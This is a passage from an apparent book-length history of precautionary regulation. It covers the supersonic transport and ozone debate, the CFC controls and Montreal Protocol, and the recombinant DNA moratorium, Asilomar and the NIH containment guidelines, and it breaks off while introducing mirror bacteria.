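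Johnston conceded that the engines might turn out cleaner than expected and that air movement in the stratosphere complicated the calculation. But he thought the effect was too large to ignore even with these uncertainties.

### The vote of March 1971

Johnston's paper can't have caused the cancellation of the American SST, because it appeared in August, more than four months after Congress had voted to end funding. The House of Representatives voted against further funding on 18 March, and the Senate agreed on 24 March, by 51 votes to 46. The House tried to revive the programme in May, but Boeing wanted far more money to restart it, and the Senate refused again.

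The Senate would probably have voted against the SST in March 1971 even without the ozone argument. It had already voted to cut the money in December 1970, by 52 to 41, three months before McDonald testified, and the majority against the programme was larger then than in March. Ozone may still have swayed a few senators, since McDonald testified before the March vote and opponents of the SST mentioned skin cancer in the debate.

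The objections about cost and noise are harder to separate, because noise also weakened the economic case for the SST. The Nixon administration had answered complaints about sonic booms by promising that the aircraft would fly supersonically only over water. That made the booms less of a political problem, but it also ruled out supersonic flights on routes such as New York to Los Angeles, and with them many possible sales. Supporters replied that the programme would protect jobs at Boeing and help the United States keep up with European and Soviet rivals.

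Cost seems to have mattered most, because Congress declined to fund an SST but did not forbid anyone to build one. Boeing could have continued with private money and did not, which suggests that neither the company nor its bankers believed the forecast of 500 sales.

### Changing estimates of the damage

In a profile for the foundation that commemorates winners of the US National Medal of Science, Brida credits Johnston's paper and lobbying with the creation of the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, which the Department of Transportation ran until 1975 to find out how high-flying aircraft would affect the atmosphere. Its scientists concluded that a fleet of 500 large SSTs with existing engines would remove about a tenth of the world's ozone, less than Johnston had feared but still a serious loss. The summary that most journalists read instead emphasised the finding that the few dozen supersonic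 aircraft then planned would do no noticeable harm. Some newspapers therefore reported that the ozone scare was over.

Two years later, the predicted loss itself almost disappeared. Laboratory chemists found that nitric oxide reacts with another fragment of water, HO₂, dozens of times faster than the models had assumed:

HO₂ + NO → OH + NO₂

Sunlight then splits the nitrogen dioxide, releasing an oxygen atom that forms new ozone, as happens in city smog. With the faster rate, aircraft exhaust at some heights produced about as much ozone as it destroyed. Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues, at NASA's Ames Research Center, calculated in the late 1970s that 100 aircraft flying at 20 kilometres would increase the ozone layer by 0.03% to 0.12%. They saw no cause for concern about any realistic fleet.

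This reassurance did not last either. By 1981 chemists had remeasured several reactions that remove OH, and the models again predicted a loss.

| When | Assumed fleet | Predicted change in the world's ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 500 aircraft at 20 km | about −50% |
| 1975 | 500 aircraft | about −10% |
| Late 1970s | 100 aircraft at 20 km | +0.03% to +0.12% |
| 1989 | 500 aircraft at 22 km | about −20% |

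The fleets differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But multiplying the late-1970s result by five, to match the larger fleets, would still give an increase of at most 0.6%. Anyone judging Johnston's warning in 1978 would have called it a mistake, and would have had to retract that by 1989.

Chemists could not settle the question by assuming worst-case values, as physicists had done for the ignition of the atmosphere. Scores of reactions in the stratosphere depend on one another, and a faster rate for one of them may increase or reduce ozone loss, so no set of values is obviously the most cautious.

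The 1989 estimate assumed engines like those of ordinary airliners, but engineers hoped to cut nitrogen oxide emissions to about a tenth of that level. *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 1999, found that if a supersonic fleet's engines emitted very little nitrogen oxide, most of the predicted ozone loss would come from water vapour, the gas McDonald had warned about.

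### Concorde and the ban over land

Britain and France went ahead with their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. The two governments paid for its development and never got the money back. Airlines had taken options on more than 70, but only 14 went into service, all with British Airways and Air France. The Soviet Union's Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year.

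It is unclear whether regulation explains this failure. In April 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, and New York's airport authority kept Concorde out until 1977. Pan American and TWA had already given up their options on Concorde in January 1973, but they could anticipate the ban because the FAA had proposed it in 1970.

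The Atlantic is a better test because the ban did not apply there. Concorde could fly at full speed for most of the way from London or Paris to New York, on some of the busiest long routes in the world. But it used about as much fuel for the crossing as a jumbo jet carrying four times as many people, and the price of oil quadrupled within a year of the American cancellations. No airline outside Britain and France bought one, even for ocean routes. The forecast of 500 American SSTs had assumed supersonic flight only over water, so a ban over land can't explain the gap between 500 and 14.

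Market economics therefore prevented the large fleet, and regulation shrank the remaining market. Concorde's effect on ozone was tiny. If 500 large aircraft would have destroyed 10% to 20% of the ozone layer, the 14 Concordes would have destroyed at most 0.3% to 0.6%, and they were smaller than Boeing's design and flew lower.

Supersonic airliners did not cause the predicted damage to the ozone layer because airlines did not want the aircraft. The chemistry behind the warning was broadly right, and the danger could return if supersonic aircraft ever became cheap to run.

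That possibility is now less remote. On 30 June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the US ban on supersonic flight over land with a noise standard (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). A White House order requires the agency to finish the standard by mid-2027 (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*). NASA is testing an aircraft designed to make a quiet "sonic thump" instead of a boom (Rowe, 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*). Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, is developing an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers.

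Noise limits don't reduce exhaust in the stratosphere, and the effect of that exhaust on ozone will depend largely on how high the new aircraft fly. Sebastian Eastham and colleagues calculated in 2022 that a fleet flying at 1.6 times the speed of sound, 15 to 17 kilometres up, would reduce the world's ozone by less than 0.1%. For a faster fleet at 18 to 20 kilometres, they calculated a loss of nearly 1%. Both figures are far below Johnston's estimate, partly because the assumed fleets burn much less fuel in the upper part of the ozone layer.

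### CFCs and the aerosol ban

CFCs sold well because they hardly react with anything. Chemists developed them around 1930 to replace refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. Manufacturers later used them to propel deodorant and hairspray, make foam and clean electronic parts. By 1974 factories were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* about what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they last for decades and drift into the stratosphere. There the ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them, releasing chlorine, which destroys ozone. Because CFCs take so long to rise and break down, the damage would continue for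 decades after people stopped making them.

Molina and Rowland could draw on work that the SST dispute had encouraged. Chemists had already measured many of the relevant reactions, and Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had described the chlorine cycle while studying rocket exhaust.

Many American consumers stopped buying spray cans before the government required anything, and in 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans. These bans were easy because butane and other hydrocarbons could propel hairspray more cheaply, and a roll-on deodorant needed no propellant at all. There was no such ready alternative for refrigerators, air conditioners and foams. Their use of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was close to its 1974 level again.

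Meanwhile, the US National Academy of Sciences kept revising its estimate of how much of the ozone layer continued emissions would eventually destroy. The estimate was about 7% in 1976, more than 16% in 1979, and between 2% and 4% by 1984. It changed for much the same reasons as the SST estimates had, because the models used the same uncertain reaction rates. In the early 1980s, a politician could reasonably have concluded that the problem was minor.

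### The ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen drastically. The October average dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1950s, when measurements began, to about 200 by 1984. No model had predicted anything like it. NASA's satellites had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors, and its scientists had not yet published them.

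The models had left out clouds. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over Antarctica until it becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Most of the chlorine there is normally locked up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which are harmless to ozone. On the surface of the cloud particles the two react:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂), and the free atoms attack ozone. They do so through a different cycle from the one that Molina and Rowland described, because free oxygen atoms are scarce in the polar air. Two ClO molecules join together instead, and sunlight breaks the pair apart into chlorine and oxygen:

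ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

Both chlorine atoms can then destroy more ozone. Like the designers of Castle Bravo, the modellers had left out a crucial reaction.

Luck played a part in this. The hole was noticed when it was because a small team had kept taking the same measurement at Halley for nearly thirty years, with no special reason to expect a discovery. In his Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 chemistry prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed to a bigger stroke of luck, which was that industry had based its products on chlorine compounds rather than bromine compounds. Bromine destroys ozone dozens of times more effectively than chlorine, and Crutzen thought that using it might have caused a catastrophic hole over the whole world in the 1970s, before anyone knew enough chemistry to explain it.

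### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Its first version required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century, and gave poorer countries ten more years. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country could not profit by refusing to join.

The negotiators did not yet have proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Some meteorologists blamed changes in the winds. NASA was still flying a research aircraft into the polar vortex from southern Chile that September, and its instruments measured a sharp drop in ozone exactly where chlorine monoxide rose. An international panel confirmed the link in March 1988 and also reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere.

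The new evidence mattered because the first treaty's 50% cut would have let chlorine in the stratosphere keep rising for decades. In London in 1990, the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Two years later, they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Every country has since ratified the protocol, as the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) notes in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

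### DuPont changes its position

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were a health hazard, and then argued for years that nobody had produced such evidence. It also looked for substitutes and found some promising compounds, but they would cost several times as much to make, and it largely stopped the work around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

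DuPont resumed its research on CFC substitutes when an international agreement became more likely. In 1986 it said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and that autumn it endorsed international limits on production. But early in March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after the scientific panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

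Critics say DuPont supported the treaty because it expected to make money from the replacements. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so it had less to lose than its market share suggests, and a ban would force customers to buy something more expensive. Others give more weight to the science, because DuPont's final change of position came within days of the panel's report. These explanations are compatible, since by 1988 breaking its 1975 promise would have embarrassed the company, and having substitutes in sight made the promise much cheaper to keep.

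The new refrigerants were less profitable than CFCs as long as CFCs were legal, so the market did not solve the problem. DuPont worked on substitutes when regulation threatened and stopped when the threat receded. But the substitutes also made regulation easier. Governments would have found it much harder to agree in 1990 on a complete ban if it had meant giving up refrigerators.

### A world without controls

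Atmospheric scientists have calculated what would have happened without limits on CFCs, whereas for most other precautions we can only guess. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, used a model of the atmosphere in which chemistry, temperature and winds affect one another. They let the production of ozone-destroying chemicals grow by 3% a year from 1974, more slowly than before, and ran the model to 2065. They compared the result with a simulation in which emissions followed the treaty.

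Growth of 3% a year doubles production about every 23 years. Over the 91 years of the simulation, it multiplies production by

1.03⁹¹ ≈ 15

The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The hole over Antarctica lasted all year, and a similar one opened over the Arctic. In the 2050s the ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed within about five years, which surprised the scientists. The air there had become cold enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By the 2060s, the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern summer, and people in a city like Washington would have burned in about five minutes.

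Actual ozone loss outside the polar regions has been a few per cent. In the notation for precautions, H₁ is this small loss and H₀ is the much larger loss simulated without controls, so the controls had a very large effect.

The simulation probably overstates the treaty's effect, because it assumes that governments and consumers would never have reacted, even as the ozone layer visibly deteriorated. It also leaves out the American aerosol ban, which came nine years before the treaty. People would almost certainly have restricted CFCs at some point, so a more realistic comparison is with a later treaty. At 3% growth, each decade of delay would have raised annual production by another 34%, and because CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere for about a century, much of the damage would have outlasted the eventual ban. The treaty probably prevented several decades of serious harm, but it is less certain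 that it prevented the near-total ozone loss simulated for 2065.

### Illegal production and slow recovery

Some manufacturers have evaded the treaty's controls. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although every country had told the treaty's secretariat that production had stopped. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese factories using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to the eastern Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

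The Chinese government inspected factories, destroyed illegal production equipment and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before the increase. The episode shows that a treaty can fail for several years before anyone notices, but also that outsiders can detect the violation by sampling the air, without entering a factory. Nuclear inspection is harder partly because a hidden centrifuge plant can't be detected so readily from another country.

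That advantage depends on having enough monitoring stations. In November 2026 the treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and discussed adding stations in poorly covered regions. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, they could not agree on how the arrangements would work for host countries. They also failed to agree on new measures against illegal trade, and postponed that subject until next year.

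Legal emissions now delay the ozone layer's recovery more than illegal ones. The treaty permits factories to make ozone-destroying chemicals as *feedstock*, raw material for other products, because its negotiators expected almost all of it to be used up. Scientists had assumed that 0.5% escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimated that 3.6% typically escapes, and found that the difference could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Old refrigerators and foams also leak ozone-destroying chemicals.

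These discoveries have pushed back the expected date of recovery. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that the 2006 official assessment projected that ozone-destroying chemicals would return to their pre-1980 level by 2049, and that the 2022 assessment moved this to 2066. Part of this 17-year delay comes from better estimates of how long the chemicals last, not from new emissions. According to WMO, the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would recover to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of its successor, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

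The Antarctic hole still opens every spring. In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, more than twice the area of the United States. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. Newman, who led the simulation of a world without controls, estimates that the hole would have been about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. Recovery is therefore hard to see in any single year, and the size of the 2026 hole does not show that the treaty has failed.

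### Why only one of the warnings needed a treaty

The SST was a bad investment, so its opponents only had to persuade Congress to stop paying for it. CFCs made money for manufacturers in many countries, and for the far larger industries that sold refrigerators, cars and electronics. If the United States alone had banned them, producers elsewhere could have taken over the business, as partly happened after the aerosol ban. A lasting solution had to include nearly every country that could produce CFCs.

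Supersonic transports (SSTs) and CFCs both had substitutes, but some of those for CFCs were not ready until later. Passengers who could not fly on an SST took an ordinary jet and arrived a few hours later. In 1978, manufacturers could replace the CFCs in hairspray, but not those in refrigerators at a price they would accept. The lack of an affordable refrigerant helps explain why the treaty came nine years after the aerosol ban, although predictions of smaller ozone losses and less interest from the American government in the early 1980s also delayed it.

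Measurements did more to strengthen the controls on CFCs than to start them. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans before anyone had detected a loss of ozone, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole. They acted on a theory they thought was probably right. Within five years, measurements had led governments to replace a planned 50% cut with a complete ban. The SST's opponents never had such measurements because the fleet didn't exist, and the predictions of its effect on ozone changed direction twice after the vote.

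Johnston, Molina and Rowland all warned about other people's products and would have lost nothing from a ban. Industry critics pointed this out at the time, though it didn't affect whether the chemistry was correct.

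## Recombinant DNA

In 1974, molecular biologists warned about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Unlike the chemists who warned about the ozone layer, they asked for a worldwide halt to experiments they wanted to do themselves.

Biologists use enzymes to cut DNA at particular places and join the pieces. They can attach a gene from a virus, a frog or a person to a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide. A bacterium given this plasmid can multiply into billions overnight, each carrying the new gene. This gave biologists enough copies of a single gene to study it, and later let companies make human insulin in tanks of microbes.

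Researchers usually chose the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*. Because it also lives in the human gut, people feared that a laboratory worker might swallow some carrying genes from a tumour virus, or a gene for a toxin. The bacteria might settle in the worker's gut, or pass their plasmids to the bacteria already living there, and then spread from person to person as gut bacteria do. If the genes caused cancer, people might not notice for years. The bacteria would have to escape, survive in people, spread and do harm, and in 1974 nobody knew how likely most of those steps were.

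### From one experiment to a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned the first experiment to cause alarm. He wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry genes into cells, and his laboratory also planned to put SV40 DNA into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack heard about the plan in June 1971 while teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Pollack feared the bacteria might cause cancer in people. Millions of people had already received SV40 in contaminated polio vaccine without any obvious rise in cancer, but a virus that multiplied inside gut bacteria would be a new kind of exposure.

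According to Grace's case study *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), Pollack complained to Berg, who was annoyed and sceptical. But Berg asked colleagues what they thought, and then put the experiment off. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that Berg also described the research that summer at a school in Sicily, where about eighty people argued about the hazards over beer until midnight. In 1972 Berg's group published a way of joining SV40 DNA to DNA from a bacterial virus in a test tube, but did not put the joined DNA into bacteria.

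Other biologists thought caution also had drawbacks. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety precautions would slow the search for a cure for cancer, and that some risk was worth accepting, even if five or ten people died. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes the speech.

The problem became more urgent that June, when Herbert Boyer described a much easier method, developed with Stanley Cohen, at a conference in New Hampshire. The method let almost any competent laboratory combine DNA from any two organisms. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy appointed a committee under Berg.

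In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria genes for toxins, or for antibiotic resistance that they naturally lacked. The other would give them DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. The letter also urged scientists to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria, because the DNA might contain hidden tumour-virus genes. The signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. The moratorium had no legal force, but Grace found that everyone observed it, including scientists who disagreed with it.

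### Asilomar

The moratorium was meant to last until an international meeting could discuss what to do next. That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, counts 155 participants, mostly molecular biologists, with 16 journalists, three lawyers and a medical ethicist.

Many of the biologists wanted to get back to work, and they tended to think other people's experiments were the dangerous ones. Pollack later admitted that he would probably have rationalised his worries away if they had threatened his own research. On the last night, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to a scientist whose microbes hurt somebody. Grace reports that the talk frightened the audience and helped push them towards an agreement.

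The organisers had expected no consensus and had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one. They overwhelmingly supported ending the moratorium and replacing it with safety rules. Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against. Henry Bourne, a historian of the period, suggests from Cohen's and Boyer's recollections that some participants were too intimidated to vote honestly.

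*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises the two principles that scientists adopted at the 1975 Asilomar conference. Researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The second principle was difficult to apply because hardly anyone could estimate the risk.

### The 1976 guidelines

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biological research, issued detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines combined physical containment, which kept microbes inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which used microbes that could not live outside it.

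| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on an open bench |
| P2 | Restricted access, warning signs and care to avoid airborne droplets |
| P3 | Inward airflow, and safety cabinets for work that might release microbes |
| P4 | An isolated area with airlocks, sealed cabinets, and showers and changes of clothing for staff |
| EK1 | The ordinary laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 |
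| EK2 | A weakened K-12, of which no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the new DNA going outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness tests in animals or people had confirmed |

The required containment level depended on where the DNA came from. The NIH assumed that genes from closer relatives of humans were more likely to carry something that could infect humans. Random pieces of DNA from most adult primate tissue therefore required either P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain, while DNA from harmless bacteria required much less containment. The guidelines also banned some experiments, including putting genes for potent toxins into bacteria and deliberately releasing recombinant organisms into the environment.

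Physical and biological containment were supposed to multiply each other's effect. A litre of dense bacterial culture holds about a trillion cells. If someone spilled a litre of an EK2 strain and one cell in 100 million could keep the new DNA going, about 10,000 such cells would remain. That would be reassuring for a microbe that rarely infects anyone, but much less so for one that needs only a few cells to start an infection. The guidelines therefore could not make every experiment safe by requiring a weaker strain.

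Scientists who broke the rules could lose their funding, so the guidelines were regulation in the sense used here. Companies that took no NIH money were exempt, but they followed the rules anyway. According to Grace, they did so more rigorously than most universities, partly because they had more money for safety and more to lose from an accident.

### What K-12 could do

The guidelines were based on the assumption that K-12 might become dangerous if it received the wrong gene. In June 1977 about fifty scientists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to examine that assumption. Many were specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria. Critics had said that Asilomar lacked such experts.

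Scientists had isolated K-12 from a patient in 1922 and grown it in laboratories ever since. In that time it had lost surface molecules that help wild *E. coli* resist the body's defences. In British studies published in 1975, volunteers swallowed billions of K-12 bacteria, which usually vanished from their stools within about a week. Researchers had also tried to make K-12 harmful by giving it genes from *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, but it did not cause the disease. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to survive stomach acid, compete with resident microbes, damage its host and spread to new hosts. A single foreign gene was very unlikely to supply all those abilities.

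The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, told the NIH that inserting DNA into K-12 could not turn it into an epidemic pathogen. Some participants objected that his summary sounded more reassuring than their discussion. They had largely agreed about epidemics, but K-12 might still pass a plasmid to a hardier gut bacterium before dying. A worker could also fall ill from bacteria that made a toxin or hormone, even if nobody else caught them.

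### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, tested the fear about tumour viruses more directly by recreating the imagined accident in mice. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. Even a mild infection leaves antibodies in a mouse's blood, so they could detect it without waiting for cancer to develop.

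Their group put the complete DNA of the virus into a weakened K-12 strain. The guidelines required them to do this in a P4 laboratory, so they used one at Fort Detrick in Maryland, formerly the centre of the American biological weapons programme. They gave mice large doses of the living bacteria, some by mouth, as might happen in an accident, and some by injection, which would give the virus a better chance of infecting them. Then they tested the mice for antibodies to the virus.

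Neither bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA nor the purified plasmid infected any of the mice. But mice did catch the virus when the experimenters cut the viral DNA back out of the plasmid and injected it, so damage to the DNA did not explain the negative results. Polyoma's DNA normally forms a ring. The experimenters had to open the ring to insert the DNA into the plasmid, and the virus could not multiply while the ring stayed open.

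One version did infect some of the mice injected with it. The group had put two copies of the viral DNA end to end inside a virus that attacks bacteria, and a mouse cell could presumably recover one complete ring from the two copies. This version was still far less infectious than polyoma itself. The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that the result deserved more attention because it showed that DNA grown in bacteria could start a viral infection by a new route.

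They were right that the route existed. But virologists already worked with ordinary polyoma, and putting its DNA into bacteria made the virus much harder to catch. The experiments were therefore good evidence against the fear that had stopped Berg, though they covered only one virus and a few ways of carrying its DNA. They did not test the risk from toxins, which a bacterium can make without releasing a virus.

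### The rules relax and the bills fail

Before those results came out, American politicians had considered much tougher controls. In 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned from a newspaper that Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. The city council held two public hearings and appointed a citizens' committee, and in 1977 it passed the first local law on recombinant DNA in the United States. The law allowed the research under the NIH rules, with some additions. Leber argues that historians have made the dispute sound more revolutionary than it was. The law evidently did not drive the industry away, since Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

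Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to do this, and Representative Paul Rogers wanted to extend federal rules to private companies. Biologists lobbied hard against strict legislation, citing the Falmouth findings and an experiment by Cohen and Annie Chang which suggested that bacteria could join foreign DNA without human help. Supporters of regulation also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones. Kennedy abandoned his bill that autumn, and Congress passed none of the others. Berg thought the prospect of commercial products also made politicians lose interest in a ban.

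Rowe and Martin's group published the polyoma experiments in 1979, too late to explain Kennedy's retreat, but the results supported the relaxation of the NIH guidelines that was already under way. A revision in December 1978 lowered the required containment for many experiments and exempted others, and by 1980 scientists could do most work with K-12 at P1. Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. In 1982 the NIH rejected their proposal but relaxed the rules again.

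### Would anything have escaped?

If biologists had ignored the Berg letter in 1974 and nobody had written any guidelines, most of them would still have used K-12, because geneticists had studied it for decades and knew it better than any other bacterium. Some of the bacteria would surely have escaped, on someone's hands or down a drain. But K-12 rarely lasts long in people, so it would almost certainly not have caused an epidemic.

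Experience in the decades since the rules were relaxed supports this conclusion. Thousands of laboratories have grown recombinant K-12 under light precautions, and nobody has traced an epidemic to it. These later experiments are the closest thing we have to a comparison group, because they used the same technique with weaker precautions. They also far outnumber those of the 1970s, so if ordinary work with K-12 were seriously dangerous, we would expect to have seen the harm by now.

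The weakened strains probably made little difference to this outcome. Biologists found the best-known one, χ1776, hard to grow, and many went back to ordinary K-12 as soon as the rules allowed. Grace notes that the weakened *E. coli* was also less crippled than its designers believed. For routine experiments, the more important protection was that ordinary K-12 was already a poor coloniser.

The guidelines may have done more good by discouraging work with other bacteria. Without them, someone might have put a toxin gene into a strain that survives well in people. The later safety record is weaker evidence about such experiments, because governments and funders continued to restrict them. The American government still does so through funding, and in July 2026 it issued a policy that prohibits federal funding for the categories of life-sciences research it considers most dangerous (United States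 Government, 2026).

The main fear about K-12 was therefore a false alarm based on a faulty premise, though scientists still disagree about whether the participants at Asilomar should have known better. The microbiologist Bernard Davis had argued early on that foreign genes would usually burden a bacterium, so natural selection would eliminate it outside the laboratory. Later discoveries also showed that genes move between species in nature much more often than people had thought. But the Berg letter had asked for time to find out, which was justified even without a high probability of disaster. The first meeting would have benefited from more researchers who studied gut infections, since they provided much of the reassuring evidence at Falmouth.

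It is harder to say how well the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace gives the example of a microbe that escapes about once a month until better precautions halve the rate, so that the average wait for an escape rises to two months. The precautions prevent half the cases if the microbe causes a mild stomach illness, but they only delay the catastrophe by about a month if a single escape can destroy civilisation. Scientists would have had to give up the research to avoid a danger of that kind, and many at Asilomar disliked any limits on science.

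### Was it worth the trouble?

Watson soon regretted signing the 1974 letter. He came to see the episode as a serious mistake, in which scientists had frightened the public about a danger they had no evidence for and then burdened their own research with rules.

The race to make human insulin is an example of what he meant. Because the American rules required such strict containment for human DNA, Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard travelled to England in 1978 to use a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, a military research site. The team had only a few weeks there and copied, by mistake, rat insulin DNA that had contaminated its samples. Boyer's company, Genentech, assembled its insulin gene chemically, so the strictest containment rules did not apply, and it announced success that September. Gilbert's team spent extra time and money because of the rules, but human insulin was not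 delayed by much, since Genentech had another method. It is harder to measure how much the rules held back scientists who had no such alternative, or who never started an experiment.

Berg thought the process had earned scientists public trust that they would have lacked if outsiders had discovered the problem first. He and the geneticist George Church also considered better laboratory safety one of the main benefits of the process. The new method had attracted many biochemists with little experience of handling microbes, and their habits shocked microbiologists. Training them was worthwhile even if recombinant K-12 was harmless, because laboratories also worked with harmful natural viruses and bacteria.

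The guidelines also became less strict as evidence accumulated. The participants at Asilomar had expected this and asked for frequent reviews. The NIH could change funding conditions far more easily than Congress could have changed a law, and the scientists wanted to be rid of the rules, so they had a reason to test whether the danger was real.

Other critics complained that scientists had too much control. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) collects objections that Asilomar let the people who stood to gain from the technology decide which of its dangers mattered, and traces how the meeting became a model for later ones on gene editing, geoengineering and AI. The organisers did narrow the agenda, and Berg and Baltimore thought the meeting succeeded for that reason. A few days of discussion might produce rules for laboratory work, but probably not agreement on whether anyone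 should alter human embryos.

### The weapons that Asilomar left out

The organisers also excluded biological weapons from the agenda, but one working group warned about military uses and recommended a ban by international treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop or stockpile such weapons, already existed. It came into force in March 1975, a month after the meeting, but had no inspectors.

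The Soviet Union had signed the convention, and Soviet biologists attended Asilomar, but at about the same time the Soviet government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, partly to exploit the new genetics. Using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover, scientists worked on disease-causing bacteria that would resist antibiotics. Western governments learned much of this from the defector Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty.

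Baltimore told Grace that natural microbes are still more promising as weapons than engineered ones, and that worry about recombinant DNA probably distracted people from them. The Soviet Union's worst known accident fits this view, because it involved a natural strain. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Dangerous microbes could escape from a laboratory and kill people, as the scientists at Asilomar had feared, but neither the restraint American biologists showed in 1974 nor the NIH guidelines had any influence on a secret Soviet plant.

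### Mirror bacteria

In February 2025, several hundred people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, and this time biological weapons were on the agenda. Another of the five themes was engineered organisms intended for release, such as crops or microbes that clean up pollution. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of those discussions, points out that the 1975 approach more or less equated safety with physical containment, which doesn't help with organisms meant to live outdoors.

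The participants also discussed a newer warning, about mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one by small steps, because an organism would have to reverse all its molecules at once.

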